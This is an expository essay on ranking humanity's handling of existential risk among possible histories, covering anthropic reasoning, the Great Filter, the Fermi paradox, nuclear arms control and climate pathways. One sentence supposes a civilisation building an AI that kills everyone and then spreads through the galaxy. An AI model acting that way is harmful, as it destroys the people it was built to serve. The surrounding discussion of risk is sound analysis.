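# Is humanity handling existential risk better or worse than it might have? Ranking our history among the possible ones

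## The question and what it compares

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Most research on the subject is about how large these risks are and how to reduce them. A smaller literature, much of it philosophy papers and forum posts, is about whether humanity is handling them better than, worse than, or about as well as it would have in most other possible histories.

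In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of artificial intelligence, asked readers of the forum LessWrong a version of this question. He asked them to suppose that Earth's alternative histories fall into a successful group and a failed group, and to consider which group ours is in. He was thinking of North Korea and the financial crisis of the time as well as human survival, and he worried that our history was in the failed group.

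Sorting histories into groups is less precise than ranking them. Our world's rank is the share of the histories under comparison that do worse than ours on a stated measure, so a rank of 80% means that four in five do worse. If seven in ten histories belong to the failed group, a world near the top of that group has failed but still ranks above more than half of all histories. A rank also makes sense if there are no such groups and histories spread out smoothly from dreadful to good, which is quite possible.

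### What counts as failing

Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, sorts existential risks into four classes. Humanity may go extinct early. It may survive but never reach technological maturity, meaning close to the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. It may reach maturity in a way that is bad and cannot be fixed. Or it may reach maturity with good prospects and later ruin them.

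Bostrom's definition counts permanent stagnation as a failure, so a history that never advances beyond the level of medieval Europe fails even though it never builds a hydrogen bomb. The definition also leaves out disasters from which humanity recovers. Bostrom observes that the two world wars and the Spanish flu barely show on a graph of world population. A history with a bloodier twentieth century could therefore rank above ours if it came out of that century with fewer weapons and better institutions.

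### Which histories are in the set

A possible world is a way history could have gone, whether imagined or, on some views of physics, real. The comparison set is the set of possible worlds we rank ours against. People seldom state which comparison set they are using, and the choice can change the answer.

Histories that branch from ours at the end of the Second World War all include Hiroshima and start with roughly the same great powers. They differ in what people did next, so our rank among them reflects post-war statecraft and post-war luck. If the histories branch from classical Athens instead, religions, forms of government and the pace of science all vary, and many of these histories may have reached the present date without a steam engine. We then have to choose whether to compare histories at the same date or at the same stage of technology. A pre-industrial world has almost no way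 to destroy itself, so ours looks reckless beside it if we compare them at the same date. If we compare them at the same stage of technology, we can't score the pre-industrial world until it has faced the dangers that ours has lived with since 1945.

An even wider set includes the histories of technological species on other planets. Every human history shares human nature, so if people are by temperament too quarrelsome to be trusted with nuclear weapons, that fault makes all our possible histories worse without changing where ours ranks among them. It would show only in a comparison with a calmer species.

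Physics may provide another set of histories to compare with ours. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which goes back to the physicist Hugh Everett's doctoral thesis, implies that every possible result of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality. If the interpretation is true, these Everett branches are as real as our own history. The comparison would still depend on when the branches split from ours. Those that split last week would have nearly the same governments, weapons and laboratories as we do, and would tie with us on almost everything.

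Other possible worlds are those that fit what we know. They share everything on record but differ in what nobody has found out, such as how near some past crisis really came to war or how hard it is to make an advanced AI system safe. A respondent in the LessWrong thread *What to read on the informal multi world model* warns against confusing these with Everett branches. When people who study AI risk speak of "worlds where the problem is easy" and "worlds where the problem is hard", as they often do, they are describing their own ignorance. The problem may be equally hard in every branch, so every branch that grows out of the present could end in extinction, even though survival is "possible" as far as anyone can tell. But the respondent thinks there is a decent chance that people much like us live on in some branches that split off centuries ago.

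Suppose, for example, that you think extinction this century is 50% likely. If your uncertainty is about a fact that all future branches share, either all of them survive or none does. If it is about something that quantum chance settles separately in each branch, about half survive. The overall chance of extinction is 50% in both cases. A comment on *Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention*, a post about deliberately making branches diverge, argues that such splitting could raise the odds that at least some branches survive but would leave the overall chance of catastrophe unchanged.

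Calculating a share also requires a weight for each history. Quantum mechanics provides weights for Everett branches, but for imagined histories we can only judge how likely each one was when it branched off. Two historians can list the same possible sequels to 1945 and disagree about our rank because they weight those sequels differently.

### Outcome, conduct and prospects

Even people who agree on the set of possible histories can mean different things by "handling risk well". They may mean the outcome so far, the quality of humanity's conduct (its care, coordination and foresight), or the chance of survival from now on.

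*How good is humanity at coordination?* (Buck 2020), by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, presents one such argument as a dialogue about nuclear weapons. One speaker, who represents Shlegeris, points to reckless policies and reported close calls, and concludes that people probably cannot handle very dangerous technology. The other replies that no nuclear weapon has been used in war or gone off by accident since 1945. Shlegeris admits that in 1945 he would have bet against that outcome and lost. But he thinks he would have won most bets about how states would behave, such as whether one would build a doomsday machine.

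In the comments on *How good is humanity at coordination?*, the user Vaniver identifies where the speakers differ. "Wild and reckless" describes actions and the thinking behind them, and a reckless act can turn out fine. Calling someone good at poker means claiming that something about the player produced the past wins and will produce more, so a lucky win last week isn't enough to justify it.

So a careless world may come through unharmed, much as a drunk driver may get home safely, and a careful world may face a harder task. For example, governments might inspect every laboratory and keep every treaty in a history where a cheap recipe for an engineered plague became public before anyone knew how to make vaccines quickly. That world would rank above ours on conduct, but its people might still be more likely to die.

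Of these, the chance of survival from now on is the hardest to observe and matters most to anyone alive. It depends on the evidence available. Bostrom gives the example of an empty cave that, for all you know, contains a hungry lion, which makes it unsafe in the sense that matters for deciding whether to go in. Past conduct is evidence about our prospects to the extent that the same institutions and habits will deal with the next danger. A good outcome is evidence too, though weaker if luck produced it.

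### Rank and probability

We could know our rank and still not know how much danger we are in. The chance of existential catastrophe over the next century might run from 0.1% to 2% in one set of possible histories and from 90% to 99% in another. A world in the middle of either set would have the same rank, but its chance of catastrophe would be at most 2% in the first set and at least 90% in the second.

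Skewed sets invite a subtler mistake. Take a hundred histories, of which ninety face a 10% chance of catastrophe and ten face a 90% chance. The median world, the one halfway along the line from safest to most dangerous, faces 10%. The mean is higher:

0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18%

Someone who knows that they live in one of the hundred worlds, but not which one, should put their own chance of catastrophe at 18%. The ten dangerous worlds account for half of the expected catastrophes. So although this person can be 90% sure of living in a typical world, they would underestimate their risk if they used the typical world's figure.

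Ties in this example also complicate the definition of rank. If ours is one of the ninety tied worlds, only ten worlds do worse, so its rank is 10%, even though no world does better. Counting each tie as half a win raises the rank to about 55%, which is closer to what people mean by "typical".

Forecasters of AI risk have already faced the question of which average to use. *Dissolving AI Risk*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, treated the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI as a distribution over possible worlds and reported a geometric mean of around 1.6%, lower than both the simple mean and the median. A commenter objected that the geometric mean is the wrong way to combine probabilities across worlds. The objection looks right if the question is how likely catastrophe is. In the hundred histories above, the geometric mean is about 12.5%, but someone who repeatedly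 drew worlds at random from that set would meet catastrophe 18% of the time.

### Reasoning from one history

We can observe only one history, so every argument about how it ranks has to start there. An inside view estimates from the details and causes of the particular case, while an outside view sets those aside and estimates from the record of similar cases. LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View* traces the terms to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky and illustrates them with a worker whose project is due in thirty days. The worker expects to complete 20% of the project a day and finish in five days. But the worker finished every earlier project just before its deadline, so the outside view suggests this one will take the full thirty days. In *Timid choices and bold forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) blamed over-optimistic forecasts on the inside view, because it anchors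 predictions on plans and scenarios.

Kahneman wrote in McKinsey Quarterly that the outside view gives the right ballpark if one chooses the class of similar cases properly. Applying it here means deciding what counts as similar to an entire human history. Daniel Kokotajlo, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, argues that people should stop using the term altogether because they now use it for many things besides forecasting from the frequency of similar events.

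The record may also mislead us through survivorship bias, the error of treating cases that survived a filter as typical of all that entered it. Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, quotes Francis Bacon's story of a man in a temple who was looking at a picture of people who had made vows to the gods and escaped shipwreck. He asked where the people were who had drowned after their vows. More pictures of survivors would not have answered his question. Bostrom also imagines a survey that asks every intelligent species in the cosmos whether intelligent life evolved on its planet. All of them would say yes, so we could learn nothing from their answers about how easily intelligence evolves unless we also knew how many species replied and how many planets there are.

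A ranking can go wrong over whether to count the histories that ended in extinction. Suppose a hundred histories branch from 1945, forty have ended in extinction by now, and twenty-nine of the sixty surviving ones are in worse shape than ours. Our history is then better than 29 of the 60 survivors, slightly below the middle, but better than 69 of all hundred. We could not find in our own past any catastrophe that would have prevented our existence. Such catastrophes make up the anthropic shadow, a term that *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, by the philosopher Teruji Thomas, takes from a 2010 paper by Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom.

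There are two competing rules for how much a person can infer from being alive to ask this question. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), a person reasons as if drawn at random from all actual observers in some chosen group, called the reference class. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), a person's own existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. LessWrong's *Self-Indication Assumption* describes SIA equivalently as reasoning as if drawn from all possible observers, weighted by the probability that each exists.

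One of Bostrom's thought experiments separates them. In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the machine makes one room with a black-bearded man inside. If it lands heads, the machine makes two rooms, one with a black-bearded man and one with a white-bearded man. The rooms are dark, every occupant knows the set-up, and you find yourself in one of them. How likely is tails?

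With SSA alone, the probability of tails is 1/2, since the coin is fair and somebody would be in a room either way. Adding SIA makes it 1/3, because three men might have existed and only one of them is in the tails world. Then the lights come on and you see that your beard is black. This was certain on tails and had an even chance on heads, so it doubles the odds of tails under either rule. The probability of tails rises from 1/2 to 2/3 with SSA alone, and from 1/3 to 1/2 with SIA added.

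*On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) applies both rules to alien life and explains that they differ over what would have happened if you had not observed what you do. Under SSA, you would have been another member of the reference class, while under SIA you would not have existed, so only SSA needs a reference class. This makes SSA awkward to apply, because its answer can depend on what belongs in the class. If the machine puts a rock in the second room instead of a man, finding yourself in the first room is no evidence about the coin, because you could not have been the rock. If it puts a gifted chimpanzee there, the answer depends on whether chimpanzees belong in the class, which Bostrom leaves as a borderline case. A reference class contains observers, whereas a comparison set contains worlds, and choosing one does not settle the other.

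Two hypotheses about the nuclear age can take the place of the coin's two outcomes: either most histories since 1945 kill everybody, or few do. SIA favours the safer hypothesis, even before we consider the historical evidence, because more people are alive if it is true. SSA does not favour it on those grounds.

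## The case that our world is typical

Before looking at anything that has happened in our world, we have no reason to think its history is better or worse than the others in the comparison set, so we treat it as a random draw. It then has a one in ten chance of being in the best tenth of the set, the same chance of being in the worst tenth, and an average rank of 50%. On this pure outside view, we should expect to be near the middle until we find evidence that we are not.

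The reasoning comes from astronomy, where the Copernican principle, or mediocrity principle, holds that our place in the universe is probably not privileged. *Solar Hegemony* (2025), a paper about which stars are likely to have observers like us, bases the principle on the statistical fact that a random sample is unlikely to come from the far end of a distribution. It also lists some successful predictions reasoned from a single case: Galileo's in 1610 that other stars were suns, Kant's in 1755 that there were other galaxies, and Shklovskii and Sagan's in 1966 that other stars would have planets.

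The method has also failed. Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, recall that Christiaan Huygens argued in 1698 that the other planets probably had inhabitants and some liquid that served the same purpose as water, because they were planets like ours. Earth is ordinary in some ways and very unusual in others, and Huygens could not use the method to tell which features were ordinary.

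In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2009 post about successful and failed Earths, one reader put our world in the top 10⁻³⁰% of all possible worlds. Another would not go that far but thought we were easily in the top 5% and clearly in the successful group. This reader reasoned that humans have existed for about 200,000 years and civilisation took only about 10,000 to develop, so it occupies one of twenty 10,000-year periods. That makes our era unusual within our own history, but it does not compare our history with any other.

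One reader replied to this comment that we have no reason to think our world is unusual. Good science doesn't start by assuming that we are special, the reader argued, and in a vast set of worlds the great majority are average by definition. The reader added that luck seems normal here, since wildly improbable things don't keep happening. Someone else answered that assuming you are typical can turn out as badly as assuming you are special.

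An average world would belong to neither the failed group nor the successful one, and most worlds need not be near the average. Yudkowsky wondered whether the distribution of worlds has two humps. If it does, the average lies in the dip between them, where there are few worlds, and a world picked at random would probably be on one of the humps.

If the distribution of quality has a single hump, most worlds are of roughly average quality, and a world with a rank of 25% may be only a little worse than the median. But whatever the shape of the distribution, the rank of a randomly drawn world is equally likely to be 3%, 50% or 97%, so there is a 95% chance that it lies outside the middle 5%.

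Lacki (2023), in *The Noonday argument*, turns this into a parable. A teacher observes that about 109 billion people have lived so far. If exactly as many were still to come, we would be at the centre of history, and Copernicus taught that we are not at the centre of things. So the teacher is 95% confident that the number still to come is not between 98 and 119 billion. Lacki's target is the Doomsday argument, which starts from the same premise and concludes that we are probably not near the very beginning of human history, so its end may not be far off. But if our position among all the humans who will ever live is random, we are as likely to be in the middle 5% as in the first 5%.

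### Treating history as a draw

Hartle and Srednicki object to the random draw itself. They compare two theories, one on which intelligent beings live in the atmosphere of Jupiter and one on which they don't. Jupiter is much bigger than Earth, so on the first theory Jovians far outnumber humans. Someone who thinks "I might have been a Jovian" multiplies the probability of the evidence under that theory by H/(H + J), where H is the number of humans and J the number of Jovians. With 7 billion humans and 700 billion Jovians, the factor is about 1/100. If the theories started out equally likely, this person becomes 99% sure, without observing Jupiter, that nobody lives there.

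Hartle and Srednicki call this the selection fallacy. Intelligent beings on Earth noticed that they existed and called themselves human; no process picked them out of a pool of humans and Jovians. The two physicists add that, since both of them are human, the same reasoning might seem to require squaring the factor, which would be wrong because their species are not independent.

*Typicality Defended* (2007) replies that we may calculate as if something had selected us even though nothing did. If the many-worlds interpretation is true, nothing selects one branch over the rest, but it may still be legitimate to assign probabilities to them. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) finds a mistake in another of Hartle and Srednicki's examples, a universe that passes through many cycles, some red and some blue. Hartle and Srednicki take the probability that we exist and see red to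 be the probability that at least one red cycle contains an observer, but that is only the probability that somebody sees red. By their rule, the probability that we exist and see red and the probability that we exist and see blue could both be close to 1, and would then add up to nearly 2.

*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) offers a test of typicality that takes a few minutes: a person writes down their personal data and compares each item with the world's population. This works because we have records of billions of other people, but we have no record of another history to compare with ours.

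However, the selection objection is weaker against histories that branch from 1945 than against Jovians. Chance and human choice produced one sequel out of many, and each sequel's weight in the comparison set is supposed to be its probability in 1945. If the weights are right, someone in 1945 should have given the best tenth of sequels a one in ten chance, and could have done so without imagining being born in another world. But we know a good deal about the following eighty years that this person did not.

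### What survival adds

We know that nuclear war has not ended civilisation. Suppose 300 worlds enter the nuclear age: 100 careful ones with a 0.9 chance of surviving it, 100 middling ones with a 0.6 chance, and 100 careless ones with a 0.3 chance. On average, 180 survive.

| Kind of world | Worlds that begin | Chance of survival | Survivors | Share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 100 | 0.9 | 90 | 50% |
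| Middling | 100 | 0.6 | 60 | 33% |
| Careless | 100 | 0.3 | 30 | 17% |

Before the test, a world of unknown kind had a 60% chance of surviving, the average of the three figures. A survivor's chance of passing a second, equal test is higher:

1/2 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.6 + 1/6 × 0.3 = 70%

Survival also raises our estimate of our rank. A world's rank is the percentage of the 300 original worlds that are less careful than it, with each tie counted as half. A careful world therefore has a rank of 83%, a middling one 50% and a careless one 17%. Our expected rank was 50% before the test, and it rises to 61% when we weight each type's rank by its share of the survivors.

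But people in every other surviving world can make the same calculation. If we rank our world among only the 180 survivors, a careful world ranks at 75%, a middling one at 33% and a careless one at 8%, and our expected rank is 50% again. Survival doesn't distinguish these worlds from one another, and people who say we are doing well because we are still here are comparing our world with those that didn't survive.

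These figures depend on the second test resembling the first. A world that avoided nuclear war because two governments learned to talk to each other may not have that advantage against a danger that a small laboratory can create. The figures also count worlds rather than people, which would matter if some nuclear wars left survivors.

Survival may also explain a puzzle from another forum discussion, which is why human ability to coordinate seems to be within an order of magnitude of what AI safety requires, when it might have been far greater or far smaller. One commenter suggested that survival and selection are enough to explain this. In a simple model, a new danger arrives every year, and the capability a world needs to withstand it follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Worlds with little capability soon die, leaving nobody to ask about the coincidence, while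 people in worlds with a great deal never come close to disaster and have no reason to ask. The people who do ask will therefore mostly live in worlds whose capability is a little greater than the worst danger so far has required.

The bell curve makes the range quite narrow. Over eighty years, a world with a capability of 1 has about a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of surviving. At 2 the chance is about 16%, and at 3 it is about 90%. A world at 3 has an 84% chance of meeting at least one danger above 2, which its people would remember as a narrow escape. A world at 6 has only about a 1 in 44,000 chance of meeting a danger above 5.

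If this is right, most worlds that have survived some scares are only just adequate, and ours is not unusual in being so. This is less alarming than it sounds, since a world at 3 meets a fatal danger about once in 740 years. But that rate depends on dangers following a bell curve, which makes extreme ones very rare. The commenter made an exception for distributions with a very fat tail, and AI may not belong to the same distribution as earlier dangers. The model also depends on our scares having been real.

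### Problems with the starting guess

A typical person may live in an atypical world. If nine worlds have a billion people each and a tenth has 11 billion, 55% of all the people live in the tenth. Populous histories are likely to be the ones with modern medicine, fertiliser and industry, and therefore with modern weapons. If we reason as though we were randomly chosen people, as we do under both the self-sampling and the self-indication assumptions, we should expect to find ourselves in a crowded and technically advanced history even if most histories at this date are poor and agrarian.

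Particular facts about our world can also quickly outweigh the assumption of mediocrity. In the three-kinds example, suppose we discover that our governments followed some reckless policy, and that 80% of careless worlds do this, 40% of middling ones and 20% of careful ones. The chance that we live in a careful world drops from 50% to 27%, and our chance of passing the second test drops from 70% to 57%. This is lower than the 60% we began with, so one discovery has more than cancelled the good news of having survived. Hartle and Srednicki insist that we may leave out data only if we can show that it makes no difference. We have a lot of data about how our world has handled its weapons, so a rank based on mediocrity alone should soon need revising.

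Some people use mediocrity to draw conclusions about worlds we can't see. They reason that we are probably typical, so most histories are probably like ours. Lacki argues that this kind of reasoning leads to an absurd conclusion. It relies on a rule that penalises a theory in proportion to the number of distinguishable observers it contains. If you apply that rule consistently, it most favours the theory that you are the only being in existence.

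Whether our history is typical also depends on the reference class. Hartle and Srednicki point out that humans are not typical of compact objects with a mass between 10 and 100 kilograms. Lacki reports that there is no consensus on the right class, and that proposals range from all sentient beings to people identical to you at this moment. Someone who wants to call our history average or disgraceful can therefore look for a class that supports that verdict.

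Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, claim that the choice matters much less than people think. In their example, Alice has spent her life in a cell and has read about countries without learning their populations. She knows that she was born in Wales. If she starts out thinking that every possible Welsh share of the combined population of Wales and the United States is equally likely, taking her birthplace into account raises her probability that Wales has more people from 1/2 to 3/4.

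Alice could instead regard herself as a draw from a wider class, the whole population of the United Kingdom and North America. The formula looks different, but the Welsh share of this class equals the combined share of Wales and the United States multiplied by the Welsh share of those two. The first factor concerns a separate unknown, so her conclusion about Wales and the United States can stand. Brewer and colleagues conclude that any class will do if it is large enough for the question, but they offer intuitive arguments and leave the formal theory to later work.

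Alice's answer is wrong. They accept this, and note that someone born in Monaco would also get 3/4 for Monaco. A single observation can mislead, and Alice would drop her conclusion once she checked an almanac.

Even if they are right, we can't use their result to rank our history. Unlike Alice's question, which stays the same when she widens the class, ours changes with the set of histories we compare. Our history may be average among those that could have followed 1945 and exceptional among those that could have followed classical Athens.

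### What other planets could tell us

Other planets might give us more histories to compare with our own. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post proposed that the best empirical estimate of Earth's chance of success is the fraction of Earth-like planets around us that have succeeded, and put that fraction at zero. An astronomer in the thread asked which planets the commenter meant, because the astronomer knew of none that met the usual definition of "Earth-like".

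Hanson had already given a more careful version in *The Great Filter* (1998). Life on Earth has spread into every niche it could reach, so Hanson expects that some of our descendants will travel between the stars if they can. Within a million years they might be expanding at close to the speed of light and visibly rearranging the matter they find. Yet none of the billion trillion stars in our past universe seems to have produced such an expansion.

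Hanson lists nine steps to a civilisation that spreads through space: the right star system, reproducing molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, our present state, and expansion into space. At least one step must be far harder than it looks. He calls the whole obstacle the Great Filter. We may have a bright future if the hard steps are behind us, but if the earlier steps were easy, something ahead of us stops almost every civilisation. Hanson therefore regards a radio signal from another civilisation as bad news, because it would suggest that the earlier steps were easy.

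We can't tell which evolutionary steps were hard from how long each one took on Earth. Hanson compares evolution to a burglar with one hour to pick five locks that take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. The burglar nearly always fails. When all five locks do open within the hour, the third takes 0.20 hours on average and the fourth and fifth take 0.24 hours each, although the fifth is ten times harder than the fourth. We could only have evolved on a planet where every step leading to us succeeded, so a step that took 300 million years on Earth might take 30 billion elsewhere.

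His own guess is that biology accounts for most of the filter. He counts about nine hard biological steps, plus getting the right planet and star and avoiding self-destruction. If each of these eleven steps stops 99% of candidates, that is enough to explain an empty sky. We would then have a 1% chance of neither destroying ourselves soon nor permanently banning colonisation, but that figure is an average across the steps, not a measurement. He thinks it possible, though unlikely, that only one world in a million at our stage escapes nuclear war or ecological collapse, but even this would leave most of the filter unexplained.

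Katja Grace argued in 2010, in the forum post *SIA doomsday*, that the filter is probably ahead of us. Her argument uses the self-indication assumption and a model with three planets and three stages of life, ours being the middle stage. In each of three possible worlds, only one planet reaches the last stage:

- If the filter comes before the first stage, one planet passes through all three stages, which makes 3 populated stages in total.
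- If it comes between the first and second stages, three planets reach the first stage and one reaches the others, which makes 5.
- If it comes between the second and third stages, three planets reach each of the first two stages and one reaches the last, which makes 7.

The worlds start out equally likely. Weighting them by their populations makes the odds 3:5:7. We then update on being at the middle stage, which one planet reaches in each of the first two worlds and three reach in the last. The odds become 1:1:3, so the chance that the filter is ahead has risen from an initial 33% to 60%. With a thousand planets instead of three, it would be 99.8%.

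The post *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future* claims that the self-sampling assumption leads to basically the same conclusion, as does a third principle, full non-indexical conditioning, which takes your evidence to be that somebody somewhere has exactly your memories. Grace's thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), is more guarded. It finds that two of the principles reliably imply that we have underestimated the risk of extinction, but that the self-sampling assumption gives different results with some parameters.

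*The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, Xu's post based on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, accepts the self-indication assumption for the sake of argument but reaches a different conclusion. A civilisation that had spread across galaxies could simulate people at our stage, perhaps a trillion times as many as would live on all the planets where civilisation fails. The assumption therefore favours, by a trillion to one, the hypothesis that civilisations expand and run such simulations, and we should conclude that we are simulated. The assumption is then not strong evidence either way on whether unsimulated civilisations face a late filter.

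Xu does not endorse the assumption, and there is good reason to be cautious about it, because adding one speculative possibility changes the conclusion from near-certain doom to near-certain simulation. Neither conclusion draws on anything we have learned about nuclear weapons or pathogens.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the silence needs no surprising explanation, because it seems surprising only when people multiply single best guesses. In their toy example, the chance of intelligent life at a star is the product of nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, we would then expect 100 civilisations, and the chance of finding none would be about 10⁻⁴⁴. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty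 21% of the time, because a few low factors are enough to make intelligent life extremely rare.

Using their own estimates of what scientists know, Sandberg and colleagues put the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at 52% before considering that we have found no sign of other civilizations. Taking that into account raises the chance to between 53% and 99.6%, depending on what one thinks we have observed. The lack of radio signals from nearby stars raises it by only a few points, but the absence of any settlement in our part of the galaxy raises it much more.

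Finding no sign of other civilisations lowers the paper's median estimate of how often life begins by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but lowers its median estimate of a civilisation's lifetime by a factor of 2 at most. The first estimate changes more because we know so little about how life begins. This absence is therefore only very weak evidence about whether we will soon go extinct. The conclusion would change if scientists narrowed their uncertainty about the steps already behind us to less than seven orders of magnitude.

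Anyone who accepts the self-indication assumption will reject this, because that assumption gives much less weight to worlds with few observers, including those in which life is extremely rare. Brewer and colleagues show how much the conclusion depends on the rule used. With full non-indexical conditioning, Alice in her cell can become 99.9% sure, from her existence alone, that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets, whereas with the rule they prefer she learns only that the universe was reasonably likely to produce at least one observer somewhere.

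*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from our existence, that other civilisations probably exist too. It argues that any model must allow for the one civilisation we know of, so we should discount models that predict far fewer than one in the observable universe. But the universe may be much larger than the part we can see. Civilisations could then be so rare that most regions the size of ours have none, and each civilisation would still find exactly one in its own region, because it would count itself.

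The silence may also be a selection effect. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) discusses the hypothesis that civilisations are rare but quickly fill the space around them. If so, we could only have arisen in a region that none of them had reached yet, and our surroundings would look empty even if most of the universe were full. Searches for signs of technology have also been very limited. *Solar Hegemony* cites an estimate that compares the searches so far to a bathtub of water out of all the oceans.

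To get a survival rate for civilisations like ours, we would need to know how many reached our stage and how many of those survived. At best, an empty sky limits only the product of the chance that a star produces a civilisation like ours and the chance that such a civilisation then expands visibly. If the first chance is 10⁻²² and the second is 0.9, a billion trillion stars should produce about 0.1 visible expansions. They should produce the same number if the first is one in a thousand and the second is 10⁻¹⁹. The sky looks the same in both cases, even though nearly every civilisation at our stage does well in the first and almost none does in the second.

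Expansion is also different from survival. A civilisation might live safely around its own star for a billion years, and we would never notice it. Or it might build an AI that killed everyone and then spread through the galaxy, and we would see the expansion even though the builders were dead. The commenter who counted zero successes conceded something close to this, since the planets around us don't seem to have failed after achieving AI.

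If astronomers one day found the remains of ninety-nine civilisations and one that was still alive, we would have a rough survival rate for technological species, and reason to be frightened. We would still not know whether our own history is better or worse than most of the histories humanity could have had.

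## The case that we have done better than most worlds would

The best evidence that our history ranks high is how well the world has handled nuclear weapons since 1945. No country has used one in war since the bombing of Nagasaki. In March 1963 President Kennedy said there could be 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, but today there are nine. South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory. The number of nuclear warheads in the world has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 now.

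Smallpox killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century. Its last natural case was in 1977, after a vaccination campaign that the United States and the Soviet Union both supported. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and every country has since joined the treaty. A UN-backed scientific panel estimated in 2022 that the layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over the Antarctic.

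Some of the nuclear trends have reversed. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The treaty expired in February 2026, after the two countries had used its only permitted extension. China had about 600 warheads in 2025 and was adding roughly 100 a year. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, has pulled out of the field.

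These outcomes raise our rank only if most other histories would have had worse ones. The fall in warheads is an improvement on our own past, not on other histories. In a history where the superpowers stopped at 500 warheads each, people would find 12,000 horrifying. Kennedy's forecast is more useful, because it records what a well-informed person thought possible at the time. But he was arguing for a nuclear test ban and warning what might happen if the talks failed. Governments signed a partial ban later that year and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, so he may have been right about histories without those treaties.

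### A safeguard nobody can name

In the comments on *How good is humanity at coordination?*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah mostly endorses the optimist in Buck Shlegeris's dialogue, who complains that people keep telling stories about things that should have gone terribly while ignoring that they turned out all right. Shah thinks the lack of really bad failures in records like this one implies some filter that makes such failures unlikely, though he doesn't claim to know what it is. Shlegeris sees no particular reason why state bioweapons programmes couldn't cause worse disasters than they have. Shah answers that there probably is a reason, but we haven't found it.

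We can infer that a safeguard exists without knowing what it is. Suppose that in 1945 it was equally likely that a safeguard existed and the chance of a nuclear disaster was 0.1% a year, or that there was none and the chance was 2% a year. Suppose also that most people would survive the disaster, so somebody would be around to record it. The chance of eighty years without a disaster was then 92% with the safeguard and 20% without it. Having had those eighty years, we should raise the probability that the safeguard exists from 50% to 82%.

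How much this changes our estimate depends on how dangerous we thought an unprotected world would be. If the chance of disaster without a safeguard was 0.5% a year, the same eighty years raise the probability only from 50% to 58%.

Shah also said that if Covid turned out to be a failure of biosecurity, he would conclude that the filter is much weaker than he might otherwise have guessed.

Shlegeris wrote in 2020 that optimists tended to put existential risk from AI at 1–10%, and people on his own, more pessimistic side at 40–80%. Whether nuclear history supports the lower figures depends on what has protected us so far. One commenter in the thread thinks the optimists believe that humanity neglects small problems because they are expensive to fix, but tries harder as the stakes rise. In the pessimists' view, the commenter says, humanity is like a toddler who doesn't know what to avoid and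 so gets hurt as badly as the surroundings allow. If our protection comes from trying harder when the stakes are high, it will work only against dangers that people recognise in time.

A safeguard that is part of human nature, such as leaders' fear of dying, wouldn't raise our rank, because nearly every human history shares it. A safeguard we happened to build, such as the hotline between Washington and Moscow, would raise our rank, because histories without it are worse off. Shah's inference doesn't identify the safeguard, so we can't tell from it which kind we have.

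### Predictions of doom

Early in the Cold War, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end in one of three ways: human life would be over, civilisation would have fallen back into barbarism after an enormous loss of population, or a single world government would control all the major weapons. None of these happened, and someone who had simply guessed that things would go on much as before would have made a better prediction.

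People have long predicted the end of the world, and as far as we know they have always been wrong. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this record counts for little, because nobody would be alive to see a prediction of total doom come true.

This reply doesn't save Russell's argument, because people survive in two of his three outcomes. Suppose he was nearly right, and out of 100 possible histories 60 end in extinction, 20 in barbarism and 19 in world government, while one avoids all three, as ours has. People survive in 40 of these histories, and only one of those 40 looks like ours. Now suppose instead that ten histories end in extinction, ten end in barbarism or world government, and 80 avoid all three. Then 80 of the 90 histories with survivors look like ours. Even after we leave out every history in which nobody survived, our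 experience favours the second view by about 36 to 1.

The reply is a stronger defense of a forecaster who expected that either humanity would go extinct or nothing much would happen, since every survivor would then see a world like ours.

Some predictions may also have failed because people listened to them. Many people were terrified of nuclear war in the 1950s and 1960s, and their fear may have made leaders more careful. It can be hard to tell afterwards whether someone like Russell made a bad forecast or gave a warning that people heeded.

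Failed predictions also do less to raise our rank the more we treat them as a sign that the danger was small. If Russell was right about the danger, most histories went badly and ours went unusually well, but if he greatly exaggerated it, most histories probably came through and ours was unremarkable.

### Climate paths

Climate is the only field in which scientists wrote down a range of futures in advance, so we can check which one we are in. Survivorship bias is not a problem here, because people would be alive to check in all of these futures.

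The first four of these paths, the Representative Concentration Pathways, were numbered 2.6, 4.5, 6.0 and 8.5 after the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. Many of the direst predictions assume the 8.5 path. By the early 2020s we were clearly not on that path and were heading for somewhere between the lowest two.

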